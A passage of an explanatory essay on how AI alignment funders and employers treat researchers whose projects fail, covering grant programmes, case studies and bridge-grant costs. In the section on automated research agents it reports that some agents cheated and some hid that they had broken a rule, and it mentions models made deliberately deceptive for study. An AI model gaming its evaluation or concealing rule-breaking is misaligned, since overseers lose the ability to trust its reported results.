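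Outsiders could check whether funders who say they accept failure are backing risky projects. *Unusual social processes that could be (or are being) trialled today* quotes a proposal for a "failure audit", which responds to the suspicion that much talk of high-risk research is for show. If a funder made 20 grants that each had a 20% chance of success, about four should succeed. The chance of ten or more succeeding would be about 0.3%, so a funder who reported that half of these grants had succeeded would probably have been funding safer projects or using a generous definition of success. A high failure rate would be harder to interpret, because choosing bad projects would also produce one.

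## How alignment employers and funders treat unsuccessful bets

Alignment funders often talk about failure the way venture capitalists do. In 2026 the Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants since 2017. EA Funds, the part of the Centre for Effective Altruism that runs the new fund, describes its money as "tolerant of failure". It expects most grants to achieve little and hopes that a few great successes will make up for the rest.

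### Accepting losses and giving second chances

A funder can accept that nine in ten grants will fail and still refuse to fund the researchers behind the failures again. EA Funds has announced who the new fund will support, how much money it will give and for what kind of work, but it has not explained how it would treat a second application from someone whose first project failed.

EA Funds argues that more people will start something new if trying is less of a burden, and it proposes making it easier to start. Whether a pilot project happens can depend on a first grant of $25,000, and people with safe jobs may not want to spend months raising money. A quick grant removes that obstacle, but it doesn't help a researcher who needs another job a year later because the pilot failed.

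The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, also practises "hits-based giving". It generally does not track what grantees do after a grant, although the body that pays the grant may ask for reports. It brings in new evaluators every year, so a researcher may be judged by people who have never heard of an earlier failure, much as French bankers stopped noticing a manager's liquidation once the 040 code was gone. But a funder that doesn't follow its grantees can't learn which failures were well run. The fund gives rejected applicants no feedback, so they can't find out whether a past failure counted against them.

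The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has the most explicit mandate to take risks. The UK government officials who designed it expected that most of its programmes might fail to achieve their ambitious aims. In ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026), chief executive Kathleen Fisher argues that a well-understood failure is often the most direct path to progress. The chair, Matt Clifford, wants programme directors to be free to stop projects that aren't working. ARIA spent £152.3 million of the £183.9 million it was allowed to spend that year. It doesn't regard the underspend as a shortcoming, because it adjusts funding as evidence comes in.

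ARIA is therefore willing to start projects that may fail and to stop them when they do. That may be a good use of public money, but ARIA does not promise the continued support that Manso's theory recommends. Researchers who expect ARIA to stop a struggling project have some reason to propose one that will show results soon. ARIA's own position is not guaranteed either. Grove (2026), in *Amid funding discord, how will we know if Aria is hitting the right notes?*, describes political expectations of public science funding as higher than ever.

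### Money between projects

After a bet fails, a researcher needs an income while deciding what to do next. Whether they can get one depends partly on details unrelated to attitudes to failure, such as who may apply and how long a decision takes. The next table compares four sources of money. One, Lightcone Commons, is a new platform through which several philanthropists fund projects together. Another, the Alignment Project, is an international fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

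| Source of money | Open to someone without an organisation? | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI Fund | Yes | Aims to be quick, with no public target yet |
| Lightcone Commons | Yes | Rounds about every three months |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, main rounds | Only with a fiscal sponsor | Six to eight months |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, expedited grants | Only with a fiscal sponsor | Usually a few weeks to a month |
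| Alignment Project | No | Eight to ten weeks planned in 2025; now closed |

Researchers who leave an organisation because its research bet has failed may have to find a fiscal sponsor (an organisation that agrees to receive and manage a grant for them) before they can apply. If they have only three months of savings, a main round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund will also take too long. EA Funds recognises the problem and notes that people who can't get funding in time may choose a PhD or a secure but less useful job.

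Charities also find it difficult to pay individuals. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing lead explains that many of the grants he found most exciting, such as grants to individuals, also created the most legal risk for the fund's host. These grants took up so much time that he found himself adjusting what he would consider. EA Funds is trying to reduce these difficulties, and the new fund can still make grants to individuals.

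The closure may also have scattered some useful knowledge. A grantmaker who watched a project fail may know whether the researcher worked well, as a founder's earlier investors may know about the founder. Funders will keep some of that knowledge, because the outgoing lead is advising the Transformative AI Fund and some of his colleagues are joining the first round of Lightcone Commons, which expects to distribute $15 million to $25 million.

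Lightcone Commons may also suit applicants who divide opinion. Each evaluator ranks the projects, and each funder chooses which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give each one. An applicant whom most evaluators distrust after a failure could still get money if one funder relies on an evaluator who disagrees. This is much harder at the NIH, which averages scores. However, personal connections could matter a great deal in a system like Lightcone Commons. A commenter on the closure announcement expected many recipients to be friends or former colleagues of the people allocating the money.

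Some funders pay people to continue their work. Manifund, a charitable funding platform, lists two grants to the research group Lyptus Research in April 2026, of $100,000 and $50,000, both labelled as bridge funding. An older list from the Long-Term Future Fund, containing disguised versions of real cases it had narrowly accepted or rejected, includes a six-month stipend to continue independent safety research. These examples don't show that such money goes to people whose work has failed, since a successful group can also run short of cash between grants.

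The outgoing lead adds that other funders now offer grants to people changing careers. These grants could help a researcher whose bet has failed, but someone who has already spent five years in AI safety may not qualify if the grants are mainly for people entering the field.

### What the next application has to show

Applicants to the Alignment Project had to list up to five of their team's most relevant earlier outputs, such as papers, patents or products. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, evaluators judged whether the team had the expertise, experience and track record to do the work. They also wanted proposals to be feasible and to go beyond small improvements on existing research.

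Someone who had refuted a promising idea could put the paper on that list, while someone whose project ended inconclusively and was never written up would have nothing to enter for those years. Evaluators could therefore treat the two failures very differently even if they didn't hold failure itself against anyone.

The wording of a team's promises in the grant can also affect whether a negative result counts as a failure. AISI planned to pay monthly in arrears, provided that grantees submitted reports on their milestones, and to check at the end whether they had met all the agreed outcomes. The guidance does not make payment depend on good results. If a team found that a monitoring method did not work on large models, it would meet its target if it had agreed to test the method, but fall short if it had agreed to deliver a working one.

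Even a grantee who met every target could not rely on a second grant from the Alignment Project. Its first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. UK AISI had expected to reopen applications in summer 2026, but now considers a similar programme that year unlikely, according to *The Alignment Project*, though it plans other academic grants. A researcher who lost support for this reason would face the same interruption as one whom evaluators rejected for failing.

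Funders can also discourage ambitious work before it starts. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas, but warned applicants of a "high bar" for new moonshots, meaning entirely new agendas for aligning AI systems far more capable than people. It also set a higher bar for new organisations. Researchers who had just given up one unusual agenda and wanted to try another would have faced both hurdles, even if nobody blamed them for the failure.

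Open Philanthropy was willing to support some ambitious work. One of its favourite areas was estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour from a model's internal structure, which is close to what ARC is attempting. It acknowledged that its list favoured areas its evaluators knew well. An ambitious idea may therefore attract funding more easily if it already has respected advocates. The call offered salaries for single projects lasting six months to two years, which is long enough to try an idea but perhaps too short for the most theoretical bets.

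### What employers and training programmes look for

There is less evidence about employers. The training programme MATS accepts about 4% to 7% of applicants and looks for commitment to its mission and a track record of research or other relevant skill. A careful project with a negative result could count towards that record, but whether it would help as much as a successful one would depend on the evaluator.

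*Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, an unsigned analysis of one MATS admissions round, gives a more precise scoring rule for applicants to empirical projects. Its origin is uncertain, so it is weaker evidence than MATS's own advice. Research skills make up 50% of the score, technical skills such as programming and mathematics 35%, and a third rating the remaining 15%. The research skills rating counts in full if the applicant's experience directly matches the projects they want to join, at 85% if it is related, and at 60% if it is distant.

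Suppose evaluators rate research skills from 0 to 10. An applicant with an 8 and directly relevant experience gets 0.50 × 8, or 4 points. An equally skilled applicant from a distant area gets 0.50 × 8 × 0.60, or 2.4 points. Even a 10 from a distant area would earn only 3 points. Someone who had spent three years on an unusual theoretical approach might lose points this way whether or not the approach had worked.

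That would penalise people for making the bet rather than for losing it, much like the founding penalty in the callback experiments. It may be sensible for a programme that needs people who can start experiments at once. But it could discourage people from unusual research just as a stigma of failure would, and persuading evaluators to forgive failure would not remove the penalty.

Admission depended on mentors as well as the scores. About 600 applicants reached the final stage, where mentors ranked the people who had applied to work with them, and about 120 received offers. A mentor who understood why an applicant's project had failed could presumably take that into account in the ranking.

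Neel Nanda, a MATS mentor who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, explains in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* that he asks applicants for a lot of work because he wants to judge their potential and not just what they have already done. This should help people with little to show for their last project, since they can prove their ability on a new task. But long applications are harder for people without an income, and Nanda was choosing trainees, not hiring for Google DeepMind.

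Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers. Seven of his former trainees were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two led research teams at AISI. If all nine were among the 50, they made up 18% of the group. The others might have been at universities or non-profits, or still in training, so they had not necessarily done badly. Figures like these help someone decide whether to apply, but they don't separate trainees whose projects worked from those whose projects failed.

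### MIRI gives up its main research direction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that was among the first to work on alignment, began a research push in 2017 to find a way of building AI that would be easier to align and wouldn't rely on the usual methods of training neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), executive director Nate Soares said the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

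Soares did not know why the research had failed. He thought the researchers might have carried it out badly, the problem might have been too hard, or the underlying theory might have been wrong. Soares was in charge and could not tell which of these was the cause, so an outside recruiter had little chance of doing so. The work was also moving too slowly for MIRI, which feared that others would build very capable AI before the work was finished. The same results might have seemed acceptable to people who expected to have fifty years.

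Some of MIRI's staff left for other work because MIRI was moving away from the research they suited best. Some stayed and tried to rescue the project, and others began new experiments. Canidio and Legros's idea of horizontal talent fits the people who left, since MIRI attributed their departures to a poor match with its new plans rather than a lack of ability. But an employer announcing departures has good reason to describe them kindly.

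MIRI kept most of this research private, so those who left could not easily show it to a new employer. They may have depended on references from the few people who had seen it, much as the founders in Schumacher and colleagues' model can depend on a single bank.

MIRI itself was in no immediate financial danger. It received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020 and $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and felt secure enough not to hold a formal fundraiser that winter. It expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million the following year. This is encouraging but weak evidence that funders forgave the failure, because they may have committed much of the money before they knew about it, and MIRI had other research under way.

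By 2024 MIRI had turned towards policy and public outreach, and its leaders wrote that it should drop failed strategies. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 update praised its humility but wondered whether people hired for technical research could make the change. An organisation can gain respect by admitting that its plan has failed and still have staff, hired for that plan, who don't suit its new work.

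### Refine misses its target

Refine was a three-month programme in London that paid people to develop new approaches to alignment. The AI safety company Conjecture ran it in 2022 under the researcher Adam Shimi, who wanted to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, he scored the first group of five at zero out of five on that goal.

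- Two participants were pursuing their own research bets, but these were not radically different from existing approaches.
- One was still developing a bet.
- One had found a neglected way to help the field grow.
- One wanted to learn more before working directly on alignment.

If each participant had a 20% chance of producing a radically new agenda, all five would fail about a third of the time, so a score of zero doesn't show that the programme was a bad bet. Shimi also wrote only a few weeks after the programme ended, which is very early to judge a research agenda. The participants had published around 25 posts on a leading alignment forum, and all five said they would highly recommend the programme.

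Shimi blamed the programme's design more than bad luck. He had advertised mostly on websites that the alignment community already read, so he attracted people who were similar in many ways. He also thought he should have selected more strictly for independence and taught participants earlier how to find weaknesses in their ideas. He came to doubt the goal itself, because training new researchers left the hard question of how to solve alignment to somebody else.

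He decided not to run a second group because other programmes were training researchers well and he preferred to return to his own research at Conjecture. With that work to fall back on, he could be frank about the result at little risk to himself. The participants apparently left with more contacts and a better understanding of the field, but what they were doing a few weeks later doesn't show how employers or funders would treat them.

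### ARIA drops part of Safeguarded AI

The third case involves far more money. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. One part would build tools for writing and checking the guarantees, and another would develop specialised AI to use those tools. For the AI work, ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) offered a single grant of £18 million. ARIA had already paid several teams to prepare proposals, and applications were due on 1 October 2025.

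ARIA then cancelled the competition. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained that ordinary commercial models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon do much of what he had wanted the specialised AI for. He already thought it more likely than not that he would reject every applicant, but hadn't realised that he could stop so late. A colleague suggested doing so, and the chief executive agreed.

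ARIA later dropped the next stage of another part of the programme, which would have tested the guarantees in settings such as energy and supply chains, and moved the focus to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, existing projects could run to their planned end, and ARIA was considering extensions for a few teams that had made exceptional progress. Further funding thus depended on results as well as on ARIA's new priorities.

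Dalrymple chose to become the programme's technical advisor, and Nora Ammann, who had helped him run it from the start, became director. Neither seems to have lost standing. The cause was unusually easy to excuse, since anyone could see how quickly AI was improving. ARIA also said its overall vision was unchanged, so it might not call this a failed bet. The teams that had prepared for the £18 million grant lost the most, and ARIA's announcements do not cover what they did next.

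### Whose failures become public

In all three cases, the people who reported the disappointment had secure positions and an audience. Soares ran a well-funded institute, Shimi had a research job waiting, and Dalrymple had the support of ARIA's leaders. A junior researcher who runs out of money and takes a job in software has less reason to publish an account of what happened, and fewer people would read it.

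An invented example shows how misleading public accounts can be. Suppose that 20 well-connected researchers and 80 others see their bets fail, and that 90% of the first group but only 40% of the second find new work in the field. If half of the well-connected researchers write about their experience but only one in twenty of the others do, about three-quarters of the 14 public accounts will come from people who found new work, though only half of all 100 researchers did.

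Reviews of past grants could correct this if they covered everyone a funder had supported. Nuño Sempere reviewed how the Long-Term Future Fund's 2018 and 2019 grantees had done, but those grants are too old to show how evaluators behave now. Reviewers also have to follow both the projects and the people, because a project's success or failure doesn't determine whether it leads to a good job.

The announcements, selection rules and retrospectives from MIRI, Conjecture, ARIA and the funders do not track any group of researchers from a failed bet to their next job or grant. They therefore do not show whether failure carries a penalty in alignment, or how large it is. Figures for start-up founders cannot replace this missing data. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports on the Transformative AI Fund's grants, including assessments of their impact, with the first due before the end of 2026. Those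 reports could provide some of the missing data if they record which projects failed and whether the same people later received another grant.

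## What carries over from start-ups to alignment research

Nobody has tracked alignment researchers after their bets failed, so the case for treating them like failed founders rests on an analogy. Venture-backed American founders recover well from failure under particular conditions. Investors have screened them, outsiders can usually tell whether a company has failed, and many employers and investors can offer another chance. A few huge successes pay for the failures, founders' skills are useful elsewhere, and most losses fall on people who agreed to take the risk. Where alignment research lacks these conditions, treating researchers the same way could have different effects.

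### Screening and visible failure

Funding works as a credential for founders even after their companies fail, and some alignment funders are selective enough to provide a similar credential. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that let people correct them, chose eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grantees through its own research.

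A research grant is probably a weaker credential than venture capital backing. A venture capital firm that keeps choosing badly loses its clients' money, but a grantmaker can choose badly for years before anyone can tell. Recruiters outside the field also may not recognise the funder's name. Funders could strengthen the credential by publishing their reasons for choosing each person. Researchers who funded themselves have no such credential, so they are more like business owners without venture capital, whose later careers were more mixed.

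Failure is also harder to see in alignment. One of the clearest cases is sparse autoencoders, tools that break a neural network's internal activity into many separate features, in the hope that each matches a concept people can understand. Interpretability researchers put a lot of work into them. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported that the tools had done worse than a much simpler method on a practical task, and that the team was giving them lower priority. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, described the team's wider move from ambitious reverse-engineering to work it can check on today's models.

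Even this bet has not clearly ended. Smith and colleagues said they were not committing to giving up on sparse autoencoders and expected them to remain useful for some purposes. In 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues were still testing whether the tools find real features (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*). In an artificial setting with known features, the tools recovered only 9% of them. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, which traces the field's research directions, concludes that they "rarely just die" and usually get absorbed into other work or fade into the background.

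A researcher may escape the stigma of failure because nobody declares the bet over. But a funder can't promise help after a failure without saying what counts as one. A workable rule would be to set a date for deciding whether to continue, and to count a decision to stop as a failure.

### Whether evaluators judge independently

A founder rejected by one investor can try another. If ten evaluators each had an independent 10% chance of backing a researcher after a failed bet, the chance that at least one would back them would be 65%. If all ten relied on the same person's opinion, the chance would still be 10%.

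Manifund's estimates suggest that money in AI safety is concentrated.

| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | Can researchers apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Only for certain kinds of work |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | No open calls |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | By email, but it doesn't answer most proposals |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | No |
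| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $45 million | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40 million | No general applications |
| Five smaller funders together | $53 million | Varies |

Coefficient Giving accounts for 54% of the total, but that probably overstates its share, because its $1 billion also covers catastrophic risks other than AI. Many of the figures are guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other.

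Several funders also share donors and evaluators. Dustin Moskovitz, a main source of Coefficient Giving's money, is providing $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn is providing the rest, and both men are funding the first round of Lightcone Commons. The head of the Transformative AI Fund is an evaluator at Lightcone Commons.

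Still, opinions within a fund can differ. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for faster grants. Established organisations also have more options than individuals. The research non-profit FAR.AI named five principal supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). A lone researcher with an unusual idea is more exposed to one unfavourable opinion. Adding a few evaluators who form their own views might help that researcher more than making the existing ones more lenient.

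### Large payoffs and short forecasts

When a start-up succeeds hugely, its investors can put the returns into the next twenty companies. A successful alignment method mainly benefits people who never paid for it, so the funder's budget doesn't grow. Investing in companies may not make it grow either. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving and its main donors' foundation, Good Ventures, by default give the Against Malaria Foundation their shares in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They do this to keep their policy funding free of any financial interest in those companies.

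Alignment funders also can't easily tell how large a success was. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". A rare breakthrough might be worth far more than a thousand failed bets cost. But while a venture capital firm can show its clients the price a start-up sold for, an alignment funder has to estimate the breakthrough's value and persuade donors to believe the estimate.

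The value of a breakthrough also depends on when it arrives. Suppose there is a fixed chance each year that advanced AI will make any later result useless, either because the problem has been solved or because it is too late. The table shows how likely a result is to arrive in time.

| Yearly chance that later results become useless | Result in 2 years | Result in 8 years | How much more the slower result must be worth |
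|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 43% | 1.9 times |
| 25% | 56% | 10% | 5.6 times |

At the higher risk, a slow theoretical bet has to promise much more than a quick experiment to be worth funding. A funder who turns it down for this reason isn't punishing anyone for failure.

Short forecasts also weaken the late rewards on which Manso's theory relies. At a 25% yearly risk, a researcher would value a reward due in five years at only 24% of its face value. Immediate benefits, such as a salary or a bridge grant as soon as a project ends, lose less of their value. But short forecasts also weaken researchers' fear for their reputations. Someone who expects today's reputations to matter for only a few more years has less reason to play safe, much like someone close to retirement. The stronger effect probably varies between researchers, and surveys of what they would work on under different forecasts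 could help to identify it.

### Skills and harm

Empirical alignment researchers' skills seem to transfer well. When Smith and colleagues deprioritized sparse autoencoders, they planned to compare different models and to study models that other researchers had deliberately made deceptive. These projects need many of the same skills.

Theorists may find it harder to move within the field. In *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, work on foundations and strategy makes up 67% of the field's notable events from 2005 to 2013 but only 6% from 2024 to 2026. A mathematician whose bet fails may find a good job in finance or software, but the field then loses someone it spent years training. Theorists could therefore benefit more from help learning experimental methods than from an employer willing to overlook the failure.

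Alignment research falls furthest short of the condition that the people who bear the harm agreed to the risk. A technique that makes models easier to control may also help companies build more powerful ones sooner. A safety method that only appears to work may persuade a company to release a dangerous model, and the greatest danger in that case is a failure that nobody notices. Funders therefore have a reason that investors in most start-ups lack to reward researchers who report their own failures.

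Funders also need to consider possible harm before a project starts. In 2026 the organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds formed an advisory panel of nine outside organisations and asked them to review 30 to 35 proposed grants whose likely benefits and harms were disputed. The panel can't veto a grant, but a check like this lets a funder tolerate failures that only waste money while still guarding against reckless projects.

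### Cheaper attempts by AI agents

AI agents have made some failed research attempts very cheap. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had been trained on the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000 in total, or $22 per agent-hour.

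*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) puts the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, excluding the computing power to train models, compared with $150 for a human researcher. The agents proposed between 44 and 221 methods for each of ten problems, such as deception and flattery, and each method took about half an hour of training. The best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, though the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Most of the agents' methods did worse than the best one, but this didn't harm anyone's career.

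This works only where a computer can score the result, and a method that scores well may not work as well in other settings. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on a commercial-scale model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Some agents also cheat. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of runs for cheating, including some in which an agent hid that it had broken a rule. They cite an argument by Bowkis et al. (2026) that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks where people can't reliably spot the researchers' errors.

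Wen and colleagues hope that agents will free people for "vaguer, riskier bets". If they do, human failures will become more concentrated in work where outsiders find it hardest to tell a good attempt from a bad one. Agents might also take over some of the routine research jobs that people could otherwise fall back on. Easier attempts could therefore make the treatment of failed researchers more important, even as they make failure less damaging in other parts of the field.

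### Recording the odds and a stopping rule

When later evaluators can see how risky a project was, people have less reason to avoid risk to protect their reputations. A funder can show this by writing down, before work begins, the chance of success and the results that would lead it to stop. Teams at X, Alphabet's laboratory for ambitious technology projects, agree on such "kill signals" at the start, according to *The Moonshot Factory Operating Manual* (Teller, 2016). Teller, who runs X, describes a project called Foghorn that made fuel from seawater. The technology worked, but the team stopped because it saw no way to match the price of petrol within five to ten years. In Xconomy's *Moonshots, Tough Tech, and Not Falling in Love With Your Robot*, X's head of robotics says that deciding in advance when to stop makes stopping less emotional.

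*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions about grants by March 2022 and scored 743 of them as true or false. The stated odds were mostly realistic, except that events the staff considered at least 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, a result based on just eight predictions. Overall accuracy was modest, with a score of 0.217 on a scale where 0 is perfect and always guessing 50% gives 0.25.

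Most of these forecasts took only seconds or minutes to make. Open Philanthropy kept them in an internal database, so it could learn from them, but grantees couldn't use them to explain a failure to someone else. To reduce stigma, a funder would have to share the original odds with later evaluators, or let the grantee do so.

Applicants could abuse the system by stating very low odds, so that nobody could blame them for failing. A funder should therefore make its own estimate, and someone other than the estimator should score it. At Open Philanthropy, the same person usually did both. Dishonest odds would still be hard to catch. If 20 bets each have a 10% chance of success, all 20 will fail about 12% of the time, so a run of failures doesn't prove that the stated odds were too high.

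A stopping rule can also end a slow project that would eventually have worked, and theoretical research may have no good measure of progress on which to base a rule. At ARPA-E, an American agency that funds risky energy research, staff can end, shrink or extend projects as they develop. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) used the agency's internal data and found that staff often changed timelines and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Goldstein and Kearney think adjusting projects in this way can make research funding more productive if the agency is also willing to take big risks at the start.

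This can be compatible with Manso's advice to tolerate early failure, because a funder can stop a project and still support the person. X does this by moving people to other projects. A funder that only makes grants would need to promise that support separately, for example through a bridge grant.

### Judging the work apart from the result

Recorded odds help an evaluator decide whether a bet was reasonable, but not whether the researcher carried it out well. A funder could ask reviewers to answer both questions using the original plan and the records of the work, without seeing the final result. If two reviewers each spent two eight-hour days on this at $150 an hour, the review would cost $4,800, or 1.6% of a $300,000 grant.

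One Open Philanthropy prediction that Prieto quotes gives a 75% chance that an expert the funder trusts will consider a grantee's work "very good" after two years. A project could meet that standard even if its main idea turned out to be wrong. Chen and colleagues separate plans from results more strictly for their AI agents. Each agent describes its method in a short paper, which the system locks before anyone sees the results, so the agent can't invent a better justification afterwards.

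In a small field, reviewers will often have heard how a project ended. They may then see warning signs in the plan that they would otherwise have missed. Researchers may also spend more time writing impressive records and less time doing research. Reviewing only a random sample of finished projects would reduce the work, but a researcher looking for a job might need a review of a project that wasn't selected.

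At X, teams that end their own projects receive applause, a bonus and a holiday, and can then choose what to work on next, Teller explained in *Celebrating Failure Fuels Moonshots* (2016). He describes asking roughly 30 people on a struggling project whether they would devote up to 18 years to it. No one raised a hand, and three hours later they agreed to stop. Teller believed all but one or two were still at Alphabet. He runs X and has no comparison group, so his account shows that the practice is possible but not that it leads to more breakthroughs. A bonus for stopping could also tempt a team to give up early, particularly if the next project looks more exciting.

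### Negative results and references

Smith and colleagues described their disappointing test in enough detail for other researchers to learn from it and for an evaluator to judge the work. They tried to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised in ways that were absent from the detector's training data. A simple method worked almost perfectly. A detector based on about 20 features from a sparse autoencoder handled familiar kinds of request but did clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap to the simple method.

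The team didn't think these findings suited a paper, so it posted them as informal notes, which took less work to write. A negative result can also earn conventional credit. The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a largely negative study of the same tools. Nanda and another member of the DeepMind team co-wrote it, so these examples don't show that an unknown researcher would get the same reception.

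A careless negative result can turn people away from a good idea. Smith and colleagues warn that no single negative result should change anyone's mind very much, and that it's extremely hard to tell a basic flaw from a fixable one. Researchers might also publish easy failures to lengthen their CVs. Funders could discourage this by giving credit only for tests that would have changed people's plans whichever way they came out. Some results should stay private because they would help people misuse AI. The researchers who found them, like those who left MIRI, then have little to show a new employer.

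A reference from the funder could fill that gap. Existing practices come close. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund guarantees that anyone who receives one of its faster grants can enter its next main round, but this endorses a new proposal rather than describing how well someone handled a failed one.

Writing a reference takes a grantmaker perhaps an hour, but it gives one person a lot of power over a researcher's future. The grantmaker may also praise a failed grantee to defend the decision to fund them. Funders could reduce both problems by answering the same few questions about everyone whose project ends: what the original odds of success were, whether the researcher followed the plan, how honestly they reported problems, and whether the funder would support them again. The grantee should be able to see the answers and reply to them.

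### What a bridge grant costs

A bridge grant pays someone while they look for their next project or job. The best evidence that gaps in funding do harm comes from American biomedical laboratories. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) examines how late NIH money affected laboratory staff. In laboratories that relied on a single R01 grant, interruptions pushed some staff out of work, and staff earnings fell by 20% relative to those of comparable people. Staff in laboratories with several R01s had no such losses. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, which suggests that universities couldn't cover even a brief interruption.

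These people lost income because of a delay, not because their research had failed. Someone whose bet has failed also needs a new idea, so the gap may last longer. Some alignment grants could help. In September 2026, the training organisation BlueDot Impact took over Coefficient Giving's funding for people who want to develop or change their careers. But a researcher can't rely on such a grant when choosing a bet unless the funder promises it in advance.

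An example with invented numbers shows what a promise might cost. A funder backs 20 bets at $300,000 each, and 10% succeed. It spends $6 million on two successes, or $3 million per success. If it also pays $75,000 after each of the 18 failures, it spends another $1.35 million, and each success costs $3.675 million. To bring the cost back to $3 million, the success rate *p* must satisfy

($300,000 + $75,000 × (1 − *p*))/*p* = $3,000,000

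which gives *p* = 12.2%. The next table shows how the result depends on the size of the bridge grant.

| Bridge grant after each failure | Cost per success if 10% succeed | Success rate that keeps the cost at $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3 million | 10% |
| $25,000 | $3.23 million | 10.7% |
| $75,000 | $3.68 million | 12.2% |
| $150,000 | $4.35 million | 14.3% |

The $1.35 million could instead pay for four and a half more bets, which would produce 0.45 successes on average. The bridge grants have to do about as much good as that, which they might do by attracting better researchers or by keeping experienced people in the field for a second attempt. If 6 of the 18 would otherwise have left the field, the funder pays $225,000 for each person it keeps, which may be less than the cost of finding and training a replacement.

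Bridge grants might also lead people to attempt bolder projects. The grants could then be worthwhile even if the success rate stayed at 10% or fell. If it stayed at 10%, each success would have to be worth 22.5% more than before to justify the grants.

No alignment funder could learn from success rates alone whether bridge grants had helped. It would need about 3,200 bets with the grants and 3,200 without to reliably distinguish a 12.2% success rate from a 10% one. At $300,000 per bet, each group would cost nearly $1 billion. A more practical test would be to promise the grants to a random half of new grantees, then check whether they proposed riskier projects than the other half and whether more of them stayed in the field.

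Some people would take the money even though they already had a job lined up. A funder could pay monthly and stop when the person starts new work. If the average recipient then received only half of the $75,000, the break-even success rate would fall to 11.1%. But people might delay accepting a job until the payments ended, a familiar problem with unemployment benefits.

### A job to return to

Canada's longer leave for new mothers guaranteed some founders a job to return to. In *Does Career Risk Deter Potential Entrepreneurs?*, the published version of that study, Gottlieb, Townsend and Xu (2022) estimate that the longer leave raised entrepreneurship by 1.9 percentage points. The reform applied to women who gave birth on or after 31 December 2000 (UVA Darden, *Job Protection and Entrepreneurship*), so the researchers could compare mothers on either side of that date.

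An AI company could make a similar offer to a safety researcher who wants to spend a year on an independent bet. The company would need someone else to do the researcher's work in the meantime, and might no longer need the old job when they returned. A year may also be too short for a theoretical project. Researchers who expect to return may hesitate to publish anything that embarrasses the company. A guarantee from a university or a government institute would avoid that conflict, but the salary might be lower.

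Large organisations can offer the same security by letting people try risky projects without leaving. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers could move to other questions when sparse autoencoders disappointed them, and X moves people between projects. Failure can still be painful. In *Moonshot Compost* (Rives, 2022), the leader of an X robotics project recalls the night before she told her team that the project was closing, weeks before its public launch, as the hardest of her career. She was still working at X three years later. Researchers who work alone have no other team to join, so promises from outside funders matter more to them.

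### Objections to rewarding failure

If funders pay people whose projects fail, some people may propose weak projects to collect the money. In the bridge-grant example, suppose the promise of $75,000 attracts five extra bets, each with a 2% chance of success, and the funder accepts them all. Each success then costs about $4.4 million instead of $3.675 million. That is a serious loss, but it occurs only if the funder fails to recognise the weak bets. A grant open to anyone would be much more vulnerable to this problem than one reserved for people who have already passed a demanding selection. The French evidence is another reason for caution, because managers who had previously failed started riskier companies than other people did.

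A funder could refuse the bridge grant to anyone who had worked carelessly or hidden bad news. But the more conditions it adds, the less a researcher can count on the money. As a reasonable compromise, the funder might guarantee a few months' pay to everyone who has reported honestly, and review the work before deciding on further support.

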